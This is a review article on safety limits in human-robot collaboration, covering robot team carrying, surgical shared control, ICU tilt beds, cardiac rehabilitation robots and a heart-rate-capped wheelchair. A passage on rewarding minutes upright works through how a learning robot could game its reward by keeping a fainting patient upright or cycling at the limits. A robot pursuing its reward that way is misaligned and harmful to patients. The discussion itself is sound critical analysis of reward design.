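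The other change coordinates the robots' policy updates. Each robot updates its own policy, so an update that seems good for one carrier may not suit the team. SAGE calculates a team-level update as a reference and corrects the separate updates when they would drift further from it.

The robots learned only part of what the filter enforced. Without the softened step, which would be removed in actual use, the share of proposals that broke a constraint fell from 29% to 21%. About one proposal in five still needed correcting, so the filter could not be switched off.

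*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not lower the performance a robot can reach if the robot trains and works with the same filter. SAGE's loss of eight percentage points is compatible with this proof, which concerns the best policy that exists under the filter. The loss suggests that ordinary training failed to find that policy, so it is only weak evidence that safety limits make a team less productive.

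### The human carrier in SAGE

When a person takes the place of one carrier, SAGE measures the person's movement and adjusts only the robots. If the person steps 0.20 m closer to a stationary robot, the gap might shrink to 0.30 m when 0.35 m is required. A filter that could change both movements would assign each partner 0.025 m of the missing 0.05 m, because that makes the total correction smallest. But the person wouldn't know about their share, so only the robot would move back, leaving a gap of 0.325 m.

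Taking the person's movement as given avoids this mistake, but the robots must then make every correction, and they may be unable to. Li and colleagues state that their constraints hold only if a permitted combination exists. The guarantee also applies only to the movement the software predicts, which may explain why some collisions remained.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows how such errors weaken a barrier. If each step can reduce the margin by e more than predicted, the guaranteed lower bound on the margin falls from zero to −e/γ. With an error of 0.02 m and γ at 0.5, the robot and the person could end up 0.16 m apart instead of 0.20 m. A designer who knows the size of the error can prevent this by adding 0.02 m to the margin required at every step.

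In physical trials, two humanoid robots and a person carried a board together, four times in each of two formations. A trip took about two minutes, the board stayed nearly level, and its smallest clearance from obstacles was about 9 cm. The trials show that the system can work with a human carrier, but they didn't include an unfiltered team for comparison, and nobody measured how hard the person was working.

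SAGE has a shared reward and an enforced limit, but its constraints cover motion and clearance, not health. A designer could add a limit on the weight the person bears. If the load weighs 30 kg and the person should carry no more than 8 kg, the robots must carry at least 22 kg between them. If there are two robots and each can hold only 10 kg, no way of carrying the load meets the limit, so the team has to put it down.

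Enforcing that limit would take more than the motion data SAGE uses. Li and colleagues point out that carriers can push and pull against each other in different ways while the load moves identically. A camera tracking the board would therefore record the same smooth motion whether the person was guiding it lightly or straining to hold it up. The grips would need force sensors, and the system would still have to interpret their readings.

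### A separate safety objective in surgical shared control

Training can also give safety its own objective, so that the policy learns to respect the limit instead of relying on an external filter to correct it. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) compared this approach with ordinary penalties in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*. A human and a robot both apply force to one simulated surgical instrument, which responds to the sum of the two forces. The instrument has to follow a straight path, go round a rigid obstacle and return to the path.

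The two partners share a team reward for progress and accuracy. In two of the methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, the same reward includes penalties for coming too close to the obstacle or touching it. The third, the epigraph method, takes these penalties out of the reward and solves

minimise z subject to max(S, C − z) ≤ 0.

C is the expected cost of the task, which is the negative of the task reward. S reflects the worst safety violation expected during the task and is positive if the instrument comes within half a millimetre of the obstacle. The larger of the two terms must not exceed zero, so the policy has to keep the cost within the ceiling z and S at or below zero.

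One route might earn 100 points for speed and lose 20 for brushing the obstacle, while a wider route earns 70 and stays clear. With penalties, the first route scores 80 and the second 70, so the first is chosen. Under the epigraph method, S is positive for the first route, and no value of z can make it acceptable. But the software learns its estimate of S from experience and has no filter to catch a mistake, so the separate objective does not guarantee safety.

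In simulation, the epigraph method kept the instrument further from the obstacle but often far from the intended path. In one test, policies trained with a spherical obstacle were given a cube in a slightly different place. The instrument overlapped the cube in 1.1% of steps under rMAPPO and never under the epigraph method. But it was within 1 cm of the intended path in only 3% of steps under the epigraph method, compared with 30% under rMAPPO. In surgery, a wide detour could also be dangerous if there is healthy tissue on that side.

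Two people then used a hand-held stylus to work with the trained robots, completing 60 episodes with the sphere. Some robots had trained with a fixed partner that pulled the instrument along the path like a spring, and others with a simulated partner that was learning at the same time. Each row of the table covers ten episodes, and the last column gives the share of time in which the robot and the person pushed against each other while both were applying force.

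| Method | Training partner | Successful episodes | Steps in collision | Opposing forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed | 10 | 1.9% | 59% |
| MADDPG | Learning | 9 | 0% | 90% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed | 10 | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO | Learning | 7 | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Epigraph | Fixed | 10 | 0% | 26% |
| Epigraph | Learning | 10 | 0% | 94% |

The epigraph robots completed every episode without a collision, and the one trained with a fixed partner was also the fastest on average. This favours a separate safety objective, but the evidence is thin. The same two people had supplied the movements used to calibrate the stylus, and the test used only one trained robot for each row. Zhang and colleagues present the results as a test of feasibility and do not claim that their method is better than a barrier filter.

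The last column matters more for the human partner's condition. A robot trained with a simulated partner could keep the instrument from colliding with the obstacle while opposing the real person 94% of the time. Over a long operation, the surgeon would tire from pushing against the robot. The team reward protects against this only by penalizing force, including the human's. The stylus couldn't measure the operator's force, so the researchers reconstructed it from the movement. The study has a shared reward and a learned safety objective, but it does not measure the surgeon's or the patient's health.

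### Attention as a safety constraint

*Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the human's condition in the barrier calculation. A person and a controller jointly steer a two-jointed arm. The software must keep the arm away from an obstacle, its joints below a speed limit, and the operator's attention, A, above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller minimises errors and effort instead of learning from a team reward.

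The model assumes that attention changes at the rate

−(0.1 + 0.05C)A + 0.15T(1 − A) + u,

where C is the difficulty of the task, T is the operator's trust in the system, and u is the effect of prompts and alarms. Attention fades faster when the task is hard, and trust helps it recover.

If A is 0.5, C is 1 and T is 0.3, attention will fall by about 0.053 per second without a prompt. The margin above the floor is 0.1. If the barrier rule lets the margin shrink by no more than 20% of its current size per second, attention may fall by at most 0.02 per second, so u must be at least 0.033.

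The robot can raise the operator's attention only by sounding an alarm, and the equation assumes that the alarm will have exactly the calculated effect. If it has half that effect, attention falls at 0.036 per second, nearly twice the permitted rate. An operator who has heard the same alarm forty times that day might not respond at all. A barrier on distance is much more dependable, because the robot can move its own arm away from the person.

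The framework's safety theorem covers the obstacle and the speed limit but not attention. Each of the three constraints has a slack variable, and the theorem holds only while a permitted action exists and neither the obstacle nor the speed constraint uses its slack. Breaking the attention floor carries the smallest penalty, and Yang and colleagues call that floor a soft constraint. The limit on the person's condition is therefore a penalty, even though it is written as a barrier function.

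Even the physical guarantee assumes that the operator's input is a disturbance of limited size, set at 1 newton metre in the main simulation. At the end of the arm's 1-metre first link, that is a push of 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. A startled person could easily push harder. Yang and colleagues tried bounds from 0.2 to 1.5 newton metres and recorded no safety violations, but the average tracking error rose from 1.27 to 2.43. A bound large enough to cover a startled person's push might make the arm too cautious to be useful.

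Attention and trust also determine the operator's share of control, which ranges from 15% to 85%. With the published settings, an operator with attention of 0.85 and trust of 0.8 gets the full 85%. If trust drops to 0.4 and attention stays the same, the operator's target share falls to about 21%, so an alert person who distrusts the robot loses most of their control to it.

Reducing an operator's control when their trust falls is worrying if the distrust is justified. In one simulation, Yang and colleagues introduced a system fault after 15 seconds. The simulated operator's trust collapsed, and the software cut the operator's share of control to the minimum. If the fault had been in the robot's sensors, the framework would have given the robot the most control just after it had failed. A safer design would respond differently to low attention and low trust, and would check the robot before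 transferring control to it.

The simulation compared the framework with a barrier filter that kept the division of control fixed. The fixed version also avoided the obstacle, and it followed the intended path more accurately. The framework scored higher on a combined measure that also rewarded matching control to the operator's modelled state, so it is hard to tell whether tracking attention improved safety.

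### Whether a guarantee can cover a mental state

The framework would need to measure the operator's attention accurately and predict how it will change for its guarantee to hold. In the simulation, the software could do both because the same equations generated and predicted the operator's attention. Yang and colleagues took the rates at which attention fades from a study of adaptive cruise control and chose several of the trust settings by hand. They propose calibrating parts of the model before each task but leave adjustment during the task to future work, so the model could become inaccurate if the operator tires during a long task.

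Measurement is also difficult. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) reviews attempts to infer workers' mental load, trust, attention and fatigue from brain activity, eye movements and other signals. These signals are indirect and share the ambiguities of heart rate and muscle activity. For example, a worker staring at the robot arm may be concentrating on it or daydreaming.

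The robot's help can also distort the reading. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) examines systems that use measurements made while they are assisting to decide how much control to take. Bad assistance can change those measurements and so move the safety boundary. The paper proposes calculating the boundary from a baseline that excludes the assistance. Such a baseline can be calculated for a vehicle's path, but it is hard to see how anyone could calculate how attentive an operator would have been without the robot's help.

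Current methods can't measure or model the operator's attention well enough to guarantee that it will stay above 0.4, but they may be good enough to determine when the robot should be careful. A designer could require the arm to move at half speed whenever estimated attention falls below 0.6, and to stop if the signal disappears. The robot could follow that rule whether or not the operator responded to an alarm. Errors in the estimate would still make the arm slow down too late or too often, but the constraint would apply to its speed, which the robot can measure and control.

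## Robotic beds and tilt tables for patients in intensive care

Unlike factory workers, patients in intensive care already wear sensors that track their heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, so a robot that moves them could respond to changes in their condition. Hospitals have tested robots that raise these patients towards a standing position and move their legs. In most of the tests, the robot only moved the patient, while nurses and physiotherapists watched the readings and decided when to stop.

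### Why staff raise patients early

Lying still for weeks causes harm beyond that of the illness itself. Joerger, Peper and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and efficacy of add-on robotic therapy for early mobilization in intermediate neurocritical care*, list muscle wasting, pressure ulcers, pneumonia, blood clots and cognitive impairment among the effects. Ferre, Batista and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Health-Enhanced Early Mobilisation in Intensive Care Units*, report that on average at least a quarter of people who survive intensive care have lasting physical or psychological problems. Staff therefore try to get patients moving within days, sometimes while they are still unconscious, a practice called early mobilisation.

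The evidence that early mobilisation helps is mixed. *Effects of early rehabilitation with a physiatrist and a registered therapist operating acute rehabilitation* followed 69 patients on ventilators. The 44 who began moving within 48 hours needed the ventilator for a median of 5.5 days, compared with 7.7 days for those who began later. But the study was observational, and patients who start sooner may already be recovering faster. In the TEAM trial, which Joerger and colleagues summarise, very early active mobilisation of ventilated patients did not significantly increase the number of days they spent alive and out of hospital. Patients who received it also had more adverse events, including unstable circulation and low oxygen.

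Unstable circulation is a particular danger when a patient goes from lying to standing. Gravity draws blood into the legs, so less returns to the heart. Normally the nervous system responds by speeding up the heart and tightening the blood vessels. Bed rest and brain injury can weaken this response, and the brain may then receive too little oxygen. Orthostatic hypotension is usually defined as a fall of more than 20 mmHg in systolic blood pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) or more than 10 mmHg in diastolic pressure (the low point between beats).

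Three weeks in bed can change how the body responds to tilting. In *MNX (Medium Duration Nutrition and Resistance-Vibration Exercise) Bed-Rest*, researchers tilted volunteers to 80 degrees before and after 21 days of bed rest. Before bed rest, the tilt raised the comparison group's average systolic pressure from 130 to 140 mmHg and their average heart rate from 55 to 75 beats per minute. Afterwards, it lowered systolic pressure from 134 to 117 mmHg and raised heart rate from 67 to 115 beats per minute.

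### How the machines move a patient

The Erigo, made by the Swiss company Hocoma, is a tilt table with motor-driven leg supports. It can tilt a patient to any angle up to 75 degrees while bending and straightening the legs at up to 80 steps a minute. Springs beneath the feet load the legs with each step, and the movement should help squeeze blood back towards the heart.

VEMOTION, from the Munich company Reactive Robotics, does a similar job, but staff don't have to move the patient onto a separate table. As Mehler-Klamt, Köstler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Mobilising Specialists be Relieved by a Robotic System*, staff strap the patient to a special intensive-care bed and dock the robot to it. The robot then moves the legs in a walking pattern, and the bed can tilt to 70 degrees.

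The evidence does not establish that the leg movement reliably keeps blood pressure up. Sarabadani Tafreshi, Riener and Klamroth-Marganska (2016), in *Distinctive Steady-State Heart Rate and Blood Pressure Responses to Passive Robotic Leg Exercise*, tested ten healthy young men on the Erigo. The effect of the leg movement depended on the angle of the table. At some angles it made no significant difference, and at others heart rate and blood pressure did not always change in the same direction.

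Sarabadani Tafreshi, Riener and Klamroth-Marganska (2017) then tested ten neurological patients with an average age of 68 in a pilot study. Leg movement raised their blood pressure, and the effect on systolic pressure was greater at 60 degrees than at 20. Doubling the speed from 24 to 48 steps a minute made no difference. None of the patients had orthostatic hypotension even without the leg movement, so the experiment couldn't show whether the movement prevents it.

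### Stopping and resuming after a head injury

*Early mobilisation by head-up tilt with stepping versus standard care* (Riberholt, Lindschou and colleagues, 2018) includes a stopping rule for patients at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen who could not report feeling faint. These patients had severe head injuries and a low level of consciousness. About 40% of people with severe brain injuries have trouble tolerating an upright position.

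Staff strap the patient to an Erigo and raise it to 30, 50 and then 70 degrees at one-minute intervals, while they watch the patient's blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and oxygen level. The patient must stay within all of these limits:

| Measurement | Fixed limit | Limit on change from the starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Above 80 mmHg | Fall of less than 30 mmHg |
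| Diastolic blood pressure | Above 50 mmHg | Fall of less than 15 mmHg |
| Heart rate | Below 180 beats per minute | Rise of less than 30 beats per minute |
| Intracranial pressure | Below 25 mmHg | None |
| Cerebral perfusion pressure | Above 50 mmHg | None |

If any reading crosses its limit, staff lower the table to 0 degrees and start again once the readings are back within the limits. The session ends when the patient has spent 20 minutes upright or after 40 minutes in total, whichever comes first. Without the 40-minute cap, staff who wanted to complete the 20 minutes could keep raising a patient whose blood pressure kept falling.

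Which of the two limits a patient reaches first depends on their starting value. A patient whose systolic pressure starts at 130 reaches the limit on change first, at 100, while one who starts at 95 reaches the fixed limit of 80 before their pressure has fallen by 30. For heart rate, the limit on change applies first in anyone who starts below 150. The heart rate of the volunteers who had spent 21 days in bed rose by an average of 48, which would have crossed the limit on change.

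Cerebral perfusion pressure is the pressure that drives blood through the brain, calculated as average arterial pressure minus the pressure inside the skull. It can be too low even when blood pressure and intracranial pressure are each within their limits. For example, if a patient's blood pressure falls from 115/70 to 95/60 while intracranial pressure is 24, average arterial pressure is now about 72. That leaves a perfusion pressure of about 48, so staff have to lower the table. The trial measured intracranial and perfusion pressure only when a patient's condition called for it, so this protection didn't cover everyone.

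The rule is not especially strict. It allows systolic pressure to fall by up to 30 mmHg, although a fall of more than 20 mmHg already counts as orthostatic hypotension. It also sets no oxygen threshold, so staff must judge when a falling oxygen level should end the session.

### Results of the Copenhagen trial

In *Early Orthostatic Exercise by Head-Up Tilt With Stepping vs. Standard Care*, Riberholt, Olsen and colleagues (2021) reported on 38 patients randomly assigned to daily tilting or standard care. Two physiotherapists and a nurse ran each tilting session, detected any trouble and lowered the table. The Erigo only tilted the patient and moved the legs.

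The 19 patients in the tilting group completed 203 sessions and had 46 orthostatic reactions, or about one every four or five sessions. Eight patients had none, so the other 11 averaged about four each. Neither group had any serious adverse reactions, and both had similar numbers of serious adverse events from all causes, with 24 in the tilting group and 22 in the other.

The paper's full title calls the exercise feasible, but it is less clear whether the trial met its own standard. The researchers wanted to be confident that at least 52% of patients would complete 60% or more of their sessions. Of the 19 patients, 14 (74%) did so, but with so few patients the lower end of the confidence interval was 51.6%, just short of the target.

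The clinical results are even less certain. After four weeks, the tilting group had a median score of 13 on a 23-point scale of consciousness, compared with 21 in the standard-care group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the tilted patients were older (median age 49, compared with 37). Riberholt and colleagues calculated that a reliable comparison of serious adverse events would need 628 patients. The trial therefore shows that trained staff can apply the stopping rule, but not that the sessions help patients or that the limits are set correctly.

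### Controllers that adjust the tilt themselves

The US patent *Tiltable bed with automatic control system* describes a bed that continuously measures blood pressure and automatically changes its angle when the reading leaves a preset range. Engineers call this closed-loop control because each measurement influences the next movement, which in turn affects the next measurement.

In *Response and Control of Heart Rate via Posture and Movement*, Wieser, Ruest and colleagues (2010) found that tilting and stepping changed heart rate clearly and repeatably in both healthy people and minimally conscious patients. But they tried to control heart rate only in healthy people.

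*Cardiovascular control and stabilization via inclination and mobilization during bed rest* (2014) describes a controller that used a model of the circulation to predict how heart rate and blood pressure would respond to different tilts and leg movements, and chose its next action from those predictions. The researchers developed and evaluated it with five healthy people and 11 bed-rest patients, then ran a feasibility study with two patients. Average heart rate came within 1 beat per minute of the target, and average blood pressure within 2.5 mmHg. The researchers warn that patients' responses depended strongly on their diseases and medicines.

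Sarabadani Tafreshi, Klamroth-Marganska and colleagues (2015), in *Real-Time Closed-Loop Control of Human Heart Rate and Blood Pressure*, avoided needing such a model by using a controller that learned to adjust the tilt as it worked. They tested it on six healthy people. The average error was 1.1 beats per minute for heart rate, 2.7 mmHg for diastolic pressure and 5.1 mmHg for systolic pressure. The errors for heart rate and diastolic pressure were within the ranges they considered medically tolerable, but systolic pressure was harder to control.

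The group later returned to building models, with limited success. *Modeling the effect of tilting, passive leg exercise, and functional electrical stimulation* (Sarabadani Tafreshi, Okle and colleagues, 2017) used data from ten healthy men and produced a reasonable model only of how heart rate responds to tilt. That model explained about 70% of the variation. Fitting a detailed model to a patient would require varying the tilt a great deal, which the paper notes could be uncomfortable or even dangerous.

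The small average errors are encouraging, but they don't show that a patient would be safe. If systolic pressure is 85 for half the session and 155 for the other half, the average error against a target of 120 is zero. A hospital would need to know the lowest pressure in each session and how long it lasted.

A controller that follows a single reading could also worsen the patient's condition. Suppose its target is a heart rate of 90 beats per minute and the patient's is 80. Tilting the patient further should raise the heart rate. But heart rate may rise because blood pressure is falling, as it did in the volunteers after bed rest, so the controller could reach its target by bringing the patient closer to fainting. It would need a separate lower limit on blood pressure that took priority over the heart rate target.

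A bed that successfully controls blood pressure can also hide clinical deterioration. A patient might maintain a systolic pressure of 110 when tilted to 60 degrees on Monday, but only when tilted to 25 degrees by Wednesday. If the bed adjusts its own angle, the blood pressure chart will look the same on both days, and only the tilt record will show the decline. A hospital using such a bed would have to chart the angle alongside the vital signs and alert a clinician when the angle falls.

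### VEMOTION after major surgery

In the VEMOTION studies, staff make these decisions. Warmbein, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-assisted early mobilization for intensive care unit patients*, tested the bed in two intensive care units at LMU University Hospital in Munich. Sixteen surgical patients had 90 sessions in total, and this part of the project had no comparison group. Conscious patients could decide how far the bed tilted. The average tilt was 31 degrees and the highest was 54. Patients mostly said they didn't want to go further.

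Nurses watched the sessions and ended them if necessary. Eight sessions ended early, four of them because the patient was exhausted. The robot shut down by itself once, when a patient pushed against it too hard. The automatic shutdown responds to force on the machine, so a fall in blood pressure would not trigger it.

The paper reports an adverse event rate of 1.8% and calls the risk comparable to that of conventional mobilisation, for which earlier research found a rate of 2.6%. It is unclear how the researchers calculated 1.8%. They recorded two episodes of pain as adverse events, but two in 90 sessions is 2.2%. Elsewhere, they use the 1.8% for two sessions that ended early, one because of pain and one because of a handling error. If the sessions were independent, two events in 90 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 8%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the robot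 is safer or riskier than moving patients by hand.

Handling errors were more common than adverse events. The researchers counted 12, including infusion lines caught in the robot's fastenings and failures to connect the robot properly to the bed. None caused harm. But if a trapped line had cut off a drug supporting a patient's blood pressure, a limit on blood pressure would have been triggered only after the pressure had fallen.

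The Munich researchers also compared the 16 patients, who had received lung transplants, with 13 retrospectively selected transplant patients whom staff had moved conventionally. Joerger and colleagues report no significant differences between the groups in time on a ventilator, length of stay in intensive care, muscle measurements or quality of life after three months. The protocol, *Robot-assisted early mobilization of intensive care patients*, had called for about 30 patients in each group, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit or harm. Six other patients had agreed to take part but were too ill to use the robot, and leaving them out may have made the robot group look healthier.

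### A pilot with neurosurgical patients

Joerger and colleagues tested VEMOTION at another Munich hospital with patients who had serious brain or spinal conditions but were conscious enough to follow simple instructions. Eleven patients had 15 minutes with the robot each day in addition to 15 minutes of physiotherapy, while seven had only the physiotherapy. The programme lasted 14 days.

The protocol required a session to stop if systolic pressure went below 80 or above 180 mmHg, if oxygen saturation fell below 90%, or if heart rate went outside 60 to 130 beats per minute or rose by more than 20%. It also required a stop for new heart rhythm problems, pain, vomiting or dislodged tubes. Monitors tracked the patients continuously, but staff set the angle of the bed by hand, and the paper describes no automatic link between the monitors and the robot.

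No session had to stop for any of these reasons, and the researchers found no adverse events related to the therapy. More than half of the robot group had a tube draining fluid from the brain, and none of these tubes came out. The smaller tilt angle probably accounts for much of the contrast with Copenhagen, where patients had 46 orthostatic reactions. The neurosurgical patients had a median tilt of 30 degrees at the start and 35 at the end, while the Copenhagen protocol went to 70. The Copenhagen patients were also less conscious, and staff began tilting them about two weeks after a severe head injury.

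The two protocols set different limits for stopping a session. For a patient with a resting heart rate of 80, the neurosurgical pilot would stop the session above 96, while the Copenhagen trial would allow the rate to approach 110. Differences between the patients may justify different limits, but neither study tested whether another limit would have protected its patients better.

Scores for physical and respiratory function rose by a median of 15 points in the robot group and 4 in the comparison group (p = 0.0002). This large difference isn't good evidence for the robot itself, because the robot group had twice as much therapy each day. The staff who scored the patients also knew each patient's group. The researchers describe the study as randomised, but they put the first ten participants in the robot group and then alternated between the groups. A fairer test would give the comparison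 group another 15 minutes of ordinary physiotherapy.

### The cost of stopping

Stopping a robot in a factory usually reduces output, but stopping a session in intensive care can leave the patient lying flat and exposed to the harms that the session was meant to reduce. The patient loses as much therapy to a false alarm as to a real one, which seems to be an argument for looser limits.

Looser limits would probably have recovered little of the lost time in Munich. The eight sessions that ended early lost at most 160 minutes in total, while the 161 planned sessions that never began lost more than 3,200. Medical reasons prevented 69 of those sessions, organisational problems such as staff shortages 42, patients' wishes 30 and other treatment 20. In Copenhagen, sessions were missed mainly because patients were transferred to another department, and unstable circulation was one of the less common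 reasons. A hospital that wanted its patients to move more would therefore gain far more from an extra nurse than from letting blood pressure fall further before a session is stopped.

Some patients are affected more than others, however. A patient whose blood pressure falls in every session may get almost no time upright, and the response to a crossed limit could be better suited to that patient. Under the Copenhagen rule, someone who tolerates 30 degrees but not 50 goes back to 0 and then starts the same climb again. Staff could still lower the patient to 0 to restore the pressure quickly, but then go no higher than 30 degrees for the rest of the session. Software could record the angle at which the pressure fell and suggest staying below it.

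Staffing also limits what these studies can show about safety. The Munich sessions needed 1.9 nurses on average, plus about 18 minutes to set up and pack away the robot. Mehler-Klamt and colleagues observed 35 conventional and 55 robot-assisted sessions and found that the robot-assisted ones took significantly longer but were easier on the staff's backs and joints. Joerger and colleagues mention that one physiotherapist might supervise several patients in robots at once. That would save labour, but the low rates of harm in these studies come from sessions with much closer supervision, and the system relies on that supervision to detect trouble.

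### A reward for minutes upright

None of these systems learns from a reward that robot and patient share. They measure the patient's condition, and in the clinical studies the staff enforce the limits. VEMOTION has a mode that uses machine learning to adjust its help to the patient's muscle effort. The 2015 tilt controller also learns, and its paper lists reinforcement learning as a keyword, but its task is to hold heart rate or blood pressure at a chosen value.

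A shared reward would be easy to define because hospitals want patients to spend more time upright, patients want to recover, and the bed already records its angle. For example, a designer might give the robot one point for every minute the patient spends at 30 degrees or more.

Without stopping limits, this reward would encourage the robot to keep a fainting patient upright. The straps hold the body up and the motors move the legs, so points would keep accumulating after the patient lost consciousness. Many of these patients couldn't object even before fainting.

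A penalty might not be enough to prevent this. Suppose the robot loses 5 points each time blood pressure falls too far, and 10 minutes of the session remain. Stopping earns nothing more. Continuing earns 10 points, or 5 if the pressure falls too far once, so the robot would continue even if that fall were certain. A very large penalty would instead encourage the robot to leave the patient flat in bed, the safest way to avoid the penalty.

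With the Copenhagen limits in place, the robot could no longer increase its reward by letting blood pressure fall too far, but the reward would still push it towards the limits, because a systolic pressure of 81 would score as well as one of 120. After a stop, the robot would gain by restarting as soon as the pressure rose above 80, so it might raise and lower the patient repeatedly. Requiring a higher pressure for restarting, such as 95 for three minutes, would prevent that. The software should also keep the baseline values from the start of the session. If it took new ones at each restart, a patient who began at 130 and restarted at 115 could fall to 85 instead of 100 before the limit on change applied.

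The reward could also affect which patients get therapy. A patient who stays stable earns 20 points in 20 minutes, while one who needs several breaks might take the full 40 minutes to earn as many. A robot that scheduled its own sessions to earn the most points would favour stable patients, even if the others needed the therapy more. Giving each patient a separate target would reduce this problem.

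But nobody knows what the target should be. Riberholt and colleagues point to a trial of 2,104 stroke patients in which early mobilisation lowered the odds of a good outcome, though patients in the trial did better with shorter, more frequent sessions. A reward for total minutes would treat two 10-minute sessions the same as one 20-minute session, although the difference may matter to the patient. Until trials establish how much time upright helps, and for whom, clinicians would do better to set the length and angle of each session themselves and use the software to keep the patient within the limits.

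## Exercise robots and wheelchairs that respond to heart rate

People recovering from a heart attack exercise with far less monitoring than patients in intensive care. At the Fundación Cardioinfantil, a heart clinic in Bogotá, about 20 people train together. Staff take each person's pulse by hand every five to seven minutes and could miss a dangerous rise in heart rate between checks. A robot with a continuous heart rate sensor could respond sooner, though it couldn't identify the cause from a high reading alone.

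### A robot beside the treadmill

In *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World* (2021), Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues placed a small humanoid robot next to one patient's treadmill in each session. A chest sensor measured the patient's heart rate. A tablet camera checked whether the patient was looking straight ahead, because looking down can cause dizziness or a fall. Every seven minutes, the robot asked the patient to rate their effort on the Borg scale, from 6 (very low) to 20 (very high).

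The robot responds to two heart-rate thresholds. A rehabilitation doctor sets the lower one at the top of the patient's healthy range. When the patient's heart rate passes it, the robot asks whether they feel well and calls staff if they don't. At the upper threshold, the robot calls staff without asking and repeats the call until someone touches its head. Staff calculate the upper threshold with the Karvonen formula:

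threshold = resting rate + effort × (maximum rate − resting rate)

For a patient with a resting rate of 70 beats per minute, a maximum of 160 and a planned effort of 60%, the threshold is 124.

Effort ratings have less influence. If a patient enters a rating above 12, the robot calls staff only if the heart rate is critical too. Otherwise it asks the patient to confirm the rating. The robot doesn't control the treadmill, so the upper threshold limits the patient's exertion only if staff answer the call and turn down the speed or slope.

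*Using a Personalised Socially Assistive Robot for Cardiac Rehabilitation* (Irfan, Céspedes Gomez and colleagues, 2020) describes a 60-year-old man whose heart rate crossed the critical threshold twice in his 13th session. The robot called staff because of his heart rate. His effort rating of 7, near the bottom of the scale, would not have prompted a call. When staff arrived, he told them he was dizzy and very tired. They lowered the exercise intensity and later referred him to the emergency room to have an artery widened and a stent fitted.

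The man's average heart rate stayed below the critical threshold in most sessions, but the robot called staff in 9 of the 35. One of those sessions involved a sensor problem. Clinicians raised the threshold, initially 120, as his fitness improved. A single case can't show how often the robot would catch such an event, or whether staff would have noticed this one anyway.

### The comparison with ordinary sessions

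Céspedes and her co-authors assigned 15 patients to the robot and 15 to ordinary sessions. Three patients dropped out of the robot group and five dropped out of the other. The paper presents this as evidence that the robot improves adherence, but a gap at least that large would arise about two times in three even if the robot had no effect.

Patients with the robot took an average of 4.6 months to finish the programme, and those in ordinary sessions took 4.7 months. Fourteen patients outside the study took 5.7 months, so taking part in a study may have affected completion time more than having a robot did.

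The strongest result was in recovery heart rate, which is how far the heart rate falls in the first minute after exercise. Between the first six sessions and the last six, this measure, adjusted for resting heart rate, rose by 136% with the robot and 68% without it. But the analysis covered only the 20 patients who finished, and part of the difference may be due to two patients in the ordinary sessions whose recovery worsened. The groups also differed in health, since more than half of those who finished with the robot were obese and none of the others were.

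Patients in the ordinary sessions wore the same heart-rate sensor, and the tablet showed staff the readings, so the comparison tested the robot's encouragement and spoken alerts rather than continuous measurement. It also didn't count the emergencies staff missed in each group, so it can't show whether the robot made exercise safer.

A follow-up, *Personalised Socially Assistive Robot for Cardiac Rehabilitation* (Irfan, Céspedes and colleagues, 2022), added 13 patients whose robot used their names and commented on their progress. These patients exercised at higher speeds and on steeper slopes. They may have already been fitter, but the researchers also suggest that clinicians had come to trust the monitoring and so prescribed harder exercise. In that case, the harder exercise would have offset some of the safety gained from monitoring.

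The personalised robot also based its progress reports partly on the number of alerts. When it mentioned their difficulties, some patients worried that they weren't recovering well. A faulty sensor could therefore interrupt one session and discourage the patient at the next.

The Bogotá robot measures the condition of real patients and has a fallback, but it follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from a shared reward.

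### A wheelchair that slows as the heart speeds up

The powered wheelchair in Manríquez-Cisterna, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *ROS 4 healthcare*, enforces its limit without waiting for staff. The user steers by leaning on a pressure-sensing cushion, while a wearable sensor reports their heart rate about once a second. Up to 90 beats per minute, the chair can travel at full speed. Between 90 and 125, the highest permitted speed is

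full speed × (125 − heart rate) / 35.

The wheelchair's speed cap is about 71% of full speed when the user's heart rate is 100 beats per minute, and about 43% at 110. At 125 the chair stops. The cap works as a simple safety filter on the user's requests, and the software smooths changes in it so that a brief jump in heart rate doesn't make the chair jerk.

In three-minute indoor trials, the chair slowed whenever the user's heart rate rose above 90, even though the user was still leaning just as far forward. The trials showed that the software followed its rule, but they didn't test whether slowing down reduced strain or prevented accidents.

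The rule limits the chair's speed, but the user's heart rate may keep rising. Manríquez-Cisterna and colleagues list physical effort, a tiring posture, difficult surroundings and anxiety as possible causes of a high reading. A slower chair gives an anxious user more time to react in a crowded corridor. But if fear pushes their heart rate to 125 halfway across a road, the chair will stop there, which will probably frighten them more and keep their heart rate above the limit. A minimum speed for leaving a dangerous place, or a companion override, would prevent the chair from trapping them.

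The same researchers tested a treadmill coach on three people for ten minutes each. Every 30 seconds, a language model encouraged them to walk faster or slower to keep their heart rate between 85 and 95 beats per minute. They stayed in that range for most of the session. The coach could only give advice, and the treadmill followed the walker's own pace. Both the coach and the wheelchair rely on a measurement, but only the wheelchair enforces a limit, and neither learns from a shared reward.

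### Practitioners who acted as patients

*Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues, 2025) did use a reward that covers both the exercise and the person's exertion. The robot leads arm exercises and chooses how many repetitions to request in each of 18 sets. It has no heart-rate sensor. Motion sensors on the patient's arm count the repetitions, and after every three sets the robot asks how the exercise felt. A language model turns the answer into an exertion score of up to 10, where 3 is moderate. Its scores were within one point of a physiotherapist's 94% of the time, but matched exactly only 48%.

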